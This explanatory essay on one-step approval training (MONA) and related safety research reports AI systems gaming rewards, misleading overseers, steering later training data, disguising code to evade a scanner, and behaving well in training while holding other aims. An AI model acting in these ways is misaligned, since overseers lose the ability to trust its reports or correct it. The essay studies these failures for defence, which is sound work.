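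The agent only needs a reader that responds predictably to tone, and a frozen model does. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. This was a single experiment in which nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, so it shows the problem can occur but not how common it would be.

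### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Method | Where the score comes from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Predict the overseer's own success | Whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent can't learn plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| 2. Predict the agent's success | How useful the overseer expects the action to be if the agent continues | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand earn nothing |
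| 3. Ask a stronger predictor | A research team or a prediction market | The predictor may favour a hack that the overseer hasn't noticed |
| 4. Let the overseer finish | The reward the overseer gets in a simulator or the real world | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5. Let the agent finish in a simulator | The simulated result | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
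| 6. Replay the real outcome | The reward the agent really gets | No protection remains |

The second method allows more than the first because judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. An editor can recognise a good chapter without being able to write one. MONA's main experiments used this method, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

The third method still relies on prediction, but it can go wrong if the predictor and the overseer have different goals. In the loan task, for example, the overseer might open a prediction market on the agent's final reward and use the price as the approval. Traders read a slanted summary, notice that its tone reveals the nationality, and conclude that the decision will probably be correct, so they bid the price up from 0.4 to 0.8. Their forecast is accurate, but the market pays them to predict the reward,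 not to report how the agent will get it. The overseer then gives the summary a high score and unknowingly reinforces a hack.

A better question for the market might be whether the overseer would endorse the summary after a full investigation. Someone would then have to do some of those investigations to settle the bets, and might still miss the hack.

The frozen-model test is an example of the fourth method, with the frozen model standing in for the overseer. This method blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not those the overseer might complete without realising it, as when a loan officer rejects an applicant after reading a gloomy summary.

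With the fifth method, the agent gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulated office has no file of scores, the agent can't earn approval by editing one. This rules out some hacks, but designers could get the same benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test the whole range. Heath began doing so in the camera-blocking game with five kinds of approver: an ideal one, one with random errors, one with a built-in mistake, and two learned ones. All five predict how an action will turn out instead of waiting to see, so Heath's work covers only the safer part of the range. The loan test remains the main evidence about approval that depends on outcomes.

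### The argument between Ngo and Shah

AI researchers were already arguing about this in 2020, when Richard Ngo wrote an essay against one-step training and Rohin Shah defended the method in the comments.

Ngo first objected that training on approval is harder. Designers only have to recognise a win to train a Go program on wins and losses, but someone has to understand the value of each move to train it on approval. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players, by years or decades. Shah replied that the overseer could let the agent finish, review the whole run, and then score each action separately.

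According to Ngo, the incentive to manipulate would return if the overseer scored steps in hindsight. Suppose an agent spends ten steps misleading its overseer into thinking that the eleventh state is excellent. When the overseer looks back, all ten steps seem to have contributed to an excellent result, so each gets a high score and training reinforces all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have done much the same, except that the algorithm would have credited the earlier steps for a high final reward based on the same false impression.

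Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over ten steps shouldn't wait ten steps before scoring. But Shah's main argument for approval was about mistakes in general. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan earn the most reward, which is the plan the agent looks for. A small error in approval is less likely to lead to disaster, because someone has to look at the plan's steps and approve them. Shah's example was an AI that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game. A person scoring its moves wouldn't have approved of this, even if they had never thought to forbid it.

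Ngo answered that a person could just as easily give a low reward to any bad behaviour they noticed. Ngo argued that if the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, the agent will still learn to gather power and resources, because these help it collect berries. Shah thought that an overseer would disapprove if they saw an agent trying to take over the world for berries, and that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards.

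Ngo also argued that scoring early might not prevent manipulation. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, finds it persuasive and gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. The overseer can't just mark the book down for containing propaganda, because the propaganda may be part of what would make it sell.

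A vaguer prediction would protect the overseer, but Ngo thought it would also make the overseer useless for difficult tasks. Someone supervising a rocket's construction has to know months ahead which bolts it will need, and Ngo expected engineering to require more precise predictions than persuasion does.

This dilemma seems too strict for some tasks. An editor can tell that an opening is promising without knowing the sentences in chapter nine, and those sentences can't persuade the editor until someone writes or imagines them. The dilemma is more convincing for tasks like the rocket, where small details decide whether a plan works. The MONA experiments don't settle this, because none of their approvers had to imagine a persuasive future in detail. They either checked a narrow feature, such as whether a summary mentioned nationality, or used the scores of an ideal player.

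Ngo's essay also contains a mathematical argument. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning will lead to the same choices as one-step training on M if the reward for each action is

M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state).

In the two-report example with γ = 0.9, the plain first report would get a reward of 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6, and the trust-building report would get 5 − 0.9 × 9 = −3.1. The second report keeps its usual score because nothing comes after it. Adding the discounted second score brings the totals back to 6 and 5, so the assistant writes the plain report.

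The formula subtracts in advance whatever the next score will add. If the manager's scores went into ordinary training unchanged, trust-building would still be the best strategy, so the choice of horizon matters for any given set of scores. Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process. Shah saw no reason to convert approval into rewards in this way, because the overseer had already worked out which actions deserved credit and the agent would have to do it again.

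Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their remaining disagreement was over whether an overseer can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought this was plausible if the overseer was more capable than the agent, for example with help from other AI systems. Ngo thought the answer depended on how that help would work in practice.

Ngo was right that when an agent has misled the overseer, scoring the whole run afterwards rewards the steps that did so. Farquhar and colleagues, including Shah, accept this point in MONA by ruling out approval that depends on observing an action's consequences. Shah gave a good reason to think that step-by-step approval can stop bad behaviour that nobody foresaw but people recognise when they see it. Neither Ngo nor Shah showed how much one-step training would reduce performance on a difficult real task.

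### Choosing between trained models

Incentives that reach past the step can return when developers choose which trained models to keep, even if every approval score is a prediction. Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant. One writes plain reports and averages an approval score of 6 over two reports. The other uses its first report to build trust and averages 7. If the company keeps the version with the higher average, it selects for trust-building, even though no training update credited the first report for the second report's score.

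Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection can undo one-step training. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes its own future inputs, as when a news recommender drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve performance but the learning algorithm acts as if it wouldn't. On this view, one-step training hides the later benefit from the learner without removing it, so another part of the training process may still respond to it.

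One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move, so it is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. A one-step learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future.

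The researchers trained agents at γ = 0 with a basic policy-gradient method, and almost all learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations with frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated. Each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, but learners that kept cooperating earned 0 per move while those that kept defecting earned −0.5, so the outer loop tended to copy the cooperators.

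Cooperation appeared even though the outer loop compared learners only on their latest reward, and even when it made this comparison after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent whose current policy is to cooperate probably cooperated on its previous move too, so its latest reward includes the benefit. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over a set number of moves, cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one.

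They found a similar effect in Q-learning with no outer loop. At γ = 0, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs. When one of these agents defected after cooperating, it earned 0.5, which raised its estimate of the value of defecting. If it then kept defecting, it earned −0.5 each time and the estimate fell again. Its estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together, at about −0.07. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result, and otherwise the agents always defected. Even so, setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour with every algorithm.

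A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for the current round was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds slightly more than 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. Ordinary learners almost never made this trade, but those in an outer loop often did.

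Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users came back more often when the articles suited them. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and more.

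More accurate recommenders might change their users more even without the outer loop, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those in the outer loop caused more change, while at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen it but doesn't measure how strong it is on a real website.

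Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment was meant to remove the incentive by making each learner's investment benefit the next one to arrive. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and replacement after every move, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender simulation, where the user populations had become different from one another.

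Choosing between two finished assistants exerts much less selection pressure than repeatedly copying the best of a thousand. A version that builds trust also has to exist before anyone can select it, and one-step training discourages trust-building if it lowers the first score. The risk is greater when developers compare many versions, repeat the process often, and judge each version by ratings from users it has already influenced.

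### Shaping the data for later training

A model can also affect later training through its own replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the replies people compare often come from the model developers are about to train. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied what happens when a model's best replies share an irrelevant or harmful feature.

They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model wrote either a good reply that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. The researchers collected four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best reply with the worst. Only the preferred reply mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When people made the comparisons, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

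When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the reply with "AI" 76.9% of the time, because a comparison records only which reply is better, not why. After further training on these preferences, the share of the model's replies that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to 100%.

The judges were right that the chosen replies were better, so the model hadn't misled them about quality. But using their choices as training data rewarded something they hadn't meant to reward. The researchers found similar effects with more worrying features, including sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation. They tested these by having the model write up to 16 replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, without training it further.

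To see whether the data could affect a different model, Hahm and colleagues trained two clean models using reward models that had learned from the skewed comparisons. The share of replies mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the one in the model that produced the data, which already linked good replies with the word "AI". In another test, the effect appeared when skewed pairs made up only 5% of a reward model's data.

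Collecting new comparisons after each round of training eventually reduced the problem. By the fifth round, mentions of AI rose much less, but the quality of the replies also improved much less.

Single-reply training gives a model no reason to skew the data deliberately, because no reply earns credit for its effect on a future reward model. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into their model and leave open whether it would arise in normal training. Their experiment therefore shows that a model's replies can influence later training, but it doesn't show that models have an incentive to use this influence. A model would need another motive to use it deliberately, such as an aim that extends beyond its next score.

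### Long-term aims in a model trained one step at a time

One-step training determines which behaviour earns reward, but it doesn't directly determine what the trained model is trying to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to how language models first learn to write. The models are trained to predict one piece of a word at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs because the text they learn from has a longer structure. Similarly, a model could learn from human writing how people carry out long plans, such as winning someone's trust before asking for a favour.

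Far-sighted approval also rewards a model for thinking ahead. Ngo pointed out that if approval reflects an action's long-term value, the best way to earn it is to work out that value. A chess program that gets a score for each move may need to look ten moves ahead to find the move its overseer will rate highest. Shah agreed that one-step training probably doesn't produce a model that thinks only one step ahead, but didn't regard limiting a model's foresight as the main benefit of such training.

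During training, a model that thinks ahead only to predict approval can look the same as one that pursues a long-term aim of its own. A chess program that aims to win and one that aims to get each move approved will make the same moves as long as the overseer approves of winning moves. They may behave differently once they can influence the overseer.

One-step training discourages a model from acting on a long-term aim only when doing so lowers its current score. A model that behaves well throughout training and acts on its aim only afterwards faces no such pressure. The character developers give a model can therefore matter even when its approval scores never reward long plans.

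Ngo thought such aims were a more likely cause of serious tampering than rewards during training. If designers take basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code, so one that succeeds has probably set out to do it. In REALab, agents often tampered by chance, but they only had to push a block. Ngo's argument applies better to systems where tampering takes skill and planning. One-step training still has a role, because Ngo accepted that an ordinary agent will learn to seek out moments when it can raise its feedback, while a one-step agent shouldn't do so systematically.

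### A shorter horizon is not always safer

Even a model with no aims of its own can stumble into a harmful long plan. Farquhar and colleagues' example of such luck, in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, also shows that a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. The following rewards would produce those totals:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
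| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

A one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A three-step agent sees the whole problem and takes the upper path again. If the 100 on the upper path came from a reward hack, the one-step agent would reach it and the two-step agent would miss it. A shorter horizon is therefore not always safer, though longer horizons did make hacking more common in the camera-blocking game.

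With an intermediate horizon, rewards beyond the horizon can also influence an action indirectly. Suppose training credits each action with its own score and the next one. The third score doesn't count towards the first action, but it affects what the agent learns to do at the second step, and the second step's score does count. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict but probably less dangerous than training directly on the later rewards. A one-step horizon removes this effect, because the first action's score doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

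## What weakens the incentive that remains, and what does it cost?

Overseers can make persuasion within a step less rewarding, but each known method has a drawback. Shorter steps leave less room for persuasion but make it harder for the overseer to judge each step's value. A second AI can expose a misleading argument, but it may also mislead the overseer. Simulating an action's consequences exposes false promises but can bring back rewards for multi-step plans. One-step training also prevents an agent from learning good plans that look bad to its overseer.

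### How long should a step be?

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website.

Suppose an assistant spends a week building a program. If the whole week is one step, the manager can run the finished program, but the assistant has had a week to decide what the manager will see. If each hour is a step, the assistant can hide less in each one, but in the first hours there is nothing to run, so the manager has to guess whether a design will work. If each line of code is a step, the manager can hardly judge a line's value.

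This choice matters more as agents take on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If a task that would take a person a day gets a single score, training on it is formally one-step, but that step contains a day's worth of decisions.

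When a program can check the answer, persuasion matters less. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they may be poor overseers for this kind of work.

Designers can also keep the step size fixed and let training look a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. If r(j) is the immediate reward at step j, the agent at step i maximises the expected value of

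r(i) + γr(i + 1) + … + γᴹr(i + M) + approval at the end of the window.

With M = 0, this is one-step training. If the window covers the whole task, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. (The printed formula takes the approval from the action just after the window, which doesn't quite match the paper's own one-step rule at M = 0. Using the last action inside the window fixes this.)

A window excludes all rewards beyond its last step, whereas a discount factor only shrinks them. Suppose a manipulation loses 1 point now and gains 100 points five steps later. At γ = 0.5 with no window, the gain is worth 100 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1 points, which is more than the loss. With M = 4, the window ends one step before the gain, so the gain counts only if the overseer foresees it and approves.

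### Does hearing the AI's argument help?

An AI's explanation of its action can inform the overseer or mislead them. Researchers can test which effect is stronger by asking people for a judgement before and after they hear the explanation.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject. Some judges then saw a single AI adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, defend its assigned statement, whether true or false. Others read a short debate between two copies of the model, one on each side. The judges then chose again. The experiments included 507 human judges in total, and the researchers repeated the tests with language models as judges.

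| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |

The single adviser didn't help people, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged worse after hearing it. That is worrying for one-step training, where the agent argues for whatever it has chosen to do.

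Debate helped people, but the 16-point gain probably overstates how much. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement, and they finished only modestly above it. Among AI judges, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but that could be due to chance.

Using several human judges helped more. When the researchers combined people's separate judgements and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

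*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compared debate to consulting a single adviser on factual claims. Debate led to more accurate judgements for all five types of judge, one human and four based on language models.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

An AI can also help an overseer without taking a side. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from a model in random order, each with a short rationale but no indication of the model's confidence. A third group worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the human answer.

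Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on questions the model got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. They did better on the questions the model got right, which offset the loss in the average. The researchers warn that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the difference.

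In training, the questions the model gets wrong matter most, because mistakenly approving a bad answer reinforces it. In the earlier example, an overclaiming report scores 8 if the manager misses the problem and 3 if the manager catches it, while a plain report scores 6. Overclaiming scores about 6.2 on average if the manager catches 36.7% of overclaims, and about 7.0 if the manager catches only 20.6%. This kind of assistance would therefore raise the gain from overclaiming from 0.2 points to 1.0, even though the manager's overall accuracy stayed about the same.

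The effect doesn't always remove the deterrent. People working alone recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, and those with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method. All three rates are far above the 40% that would deter overclaiming in the example.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who saw a model's judgement along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting judgements seemed to reduce this over-reliance on the model, so an overseer who wants to hear the AI's argument should probably hear the opposing argument too.

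### Rewarding a critic

Those experiments tested models that hadn't been trained against the judge. Training is a harder test because it gives a model many chances to learn what the judge will accept.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the scores. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward r was the share of votes in favour.

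In debate training, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, where r is the score the judge gave the solution. If the judge would otherwise give a wrong solution 0.9, the critic would get only 0.1, so it gains by exposing the mistake. The solver then has less to gain from making bad work look good.

Under ordinary training, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, because the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the small difference in peak accuracy less important than keeping accuracy stable, since a developer without an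 answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words, but a short limit can force the critic to leave out detail that would have helped the judge. They expect players trained through debate to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them in some way. They also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

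Debate suits one-step approval because it can finish before anyone carries out the action, so the score doesn't depend on real outcomes. But this experiment used mathematics problems and an AI judge. A critic may find it harder to show a person what is wrong with a business plan than to point out a false step in a proof.

### Showing the overseer what would happen

A false promise loses its appeal once the overseer sees how things turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, where a language model simulates the consequences of a reply and the rater sees them before scoring it.

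Their main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer was choosing among three products and wanted a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, another model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked which of two conversations it preferred. In one version of the training it picked right after deciding what to buy, and in the other it first learned whether the product had the feature it wanted.

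The researchers measured the customer's true benefit separately. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Paying $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $1,000 would count as 0.67.

A chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true benefit of −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true benefit to 0.18.

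The researchers then had 200 people try two finished chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

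People could barely tell the two chatbots apart until they saw the outcome. This is strong evidence that hindsight can remove the reward for a simple lie within one step. However, the outcome was unusually easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect, but the chatbot's words must not influence it. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt, so that a boast about a television can't make the simulated television any better. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, the true benefit was 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings.

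They also prove that ratings become more accurate as the simulation covers more time. If it runs for N steps and rewards vary by at most R per step, the error in comparing two replies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight, and about 0.05 with 50.

The drawback is that a longer simulation also rewards longer plans. In the two-report example, a simulation that stops at the first report exposes overclaiming. But if it continues to the second report and the manager scores the first report by the total for both, the assistant again gains by building trust.

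Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for this reason. In their loan task, outcome-based approval led the agent to covertly include nationality in its summaries. For strongly superhuman systems, they think it will be safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to address single-step reward hacking by other means, such as assisting the overseer.

Simulating only facts about the present action, such as whether the television has the feature, should reduce the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the loan summaries also earned their scores through a factual outcome, a correct decision. Heath describes a similar dilemma for an AI that runs scientific experiments. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, while one who rewards only following a preregistered plan may prevent the AI from discovering anything.

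### Leaving beliefs out of the reward

Another approach leaves the overseer's changed beliefs out of the calculation. In a path-specific objective, the designer chooses which causal paths from an action to the reward should count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use such objectives to remove the incentive to control anything "delicate", which could include an overseer's beliefs.

Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under evaluation and ā a harmless default action. The designer predicts the value Z would have under ā, then calculates the reward a would earn if Z had that value. This calculation excludes any benefit from changing Z but still counts benefits along other paths.

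In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific calculation treats the person as still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to a change in the person's position even though it has no reason to cause one.

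Suppose a manager rates a program by adding the number of tests it passes to a score for the overall impression given by the assistant's covering note. The default is a plain note, which scores 3.

| Submission | Tests passed | Impression | Ordinary score | Score with impression fixed at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good program, plain note | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Good program, note with a useful warning | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
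| Weak program, boastful note | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Fixing the impression removes the reward for boasting, so the assistant does better by writing a good program. But it also removes the reward for the useful warning, because the calculation ignores every effect on the manager's impression, including the effects of honest information. If the work is itself a written report, there may be nothing left to score, because the report can affect the approval only through the manager's beliefs.

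The method needs a causal model of the overseer. Designers have to decide which variables are delicate, observe them at least partly, and predict how they would have developed under the default. For the prediction, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. They show that decoupled approval, current-reward-function optimisation and counterfactual reward functions all fit this scheme.

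Experiments can't measure path-specific effects over several steps without further assumptions, because the calculation combines the results of two actions that can't both happen. Experiments can measure these effects within a single time step, which makes the idea easier to combine with one-step training. In the example, a designer could attach the same plain note to every program before the manager scores it, so the manager would come close to judging the work without hearing the AI's argument.

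Z can still change as a side effect. When the researchers tested path-specific objectives in the news-recommender simulation from the work on hidden incentives, users' interests still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Averaged over 100 runs, the drift was smaller than under ordinary selection, with little loss of accuracy.

### What can't the agent learn?

In principle, one-step training doesn't have to make an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this, and both depend on how good the approval is.

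Suppose the approval for an action equals the highest total reward that anyone could earn after it. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, as a perfect planner would, so one-step training with ideal approval loses no performance.

Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward a particular expert would go on to earn after that action. The agent picks the action with the highest approval, and the expert's own choice is among the options, so the agent's choice is at least as good by this standard at every step. The full policy therefore earns at least as much as the expert would. One-step training could do better than imitation, which can only copy what the expert does.

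An example with three opening moves shows the difference between the two results:

| Opening move | Final score if the expert continues | Final score with perfect play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert's usual move | 6 | 6 |
| A move the expert tends to overlook | 7 | 7 |
| A surprising move | 2 | 10 |

The expert plays the usual move and gets 6. An agent trained on the expert's valuations picks the overlooked move and gets 7. It rejects the surprising move because the expert wouldn't know how to follow it up and so values it at 2. With ideal approval, the agent would play the surprising move and get 10.

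The best-known real example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no human overseer would have predicted its value.

In principle, repeated training could recover some of these moves. Once the agent has learned better follow-ups, the overseer could value each opening by how well the agent, rather than the expert, would continue from it, and then train the agent again. In the example, the surprising move's value would then rise from 2 towards 10. But the overseer would have to predict how an agent that is now better than the expert would play. Watching how the agent's games turn out would be easier, but approval would then depend on outcomes again.

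The theorem about ideal approval is also limited, because "ideal" means best for earning the reward that the designers wrote down. If that reward has a loophole, ideal approval is high for every step towards exploiting it, and one-step training teaches the same hack as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the camera-blocking game, the researchers avoided this by taking the approval from a player of the intended game. The protection comes from the overseer not valuing the hack, so it depends on the same limits that rule out move 37.

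Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is good. In most real work, a baffling plan that scores well could be a discovery or a way of fooling the measurement, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. One-step approval gives up the discoveries along with the plans that fool the measurement.

### When is the cost worth paying?

Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for AI systems at the time, and they advised developers to first improve how they monitor systems and detect reward hacking. Their paper describes research experiments, not a product.

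The MONA paper suggests that monitoring is unlikely to be enough for more capable systems. In its hypothetical example, an agent training to make money online discovers that it can send people ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalise the agent. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

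They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which can leave resistant infections behind. So they suggest MONA may be worth using earlier in special cases, when developers can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

Their advice for 2025 also assumed that agents were fairly weak and that developers used them where little was at stake. This is less true as agents take on longer tasks. But nobody has measured how much ability a frontier model would lose if its developers trained it this way on long, difficult work.
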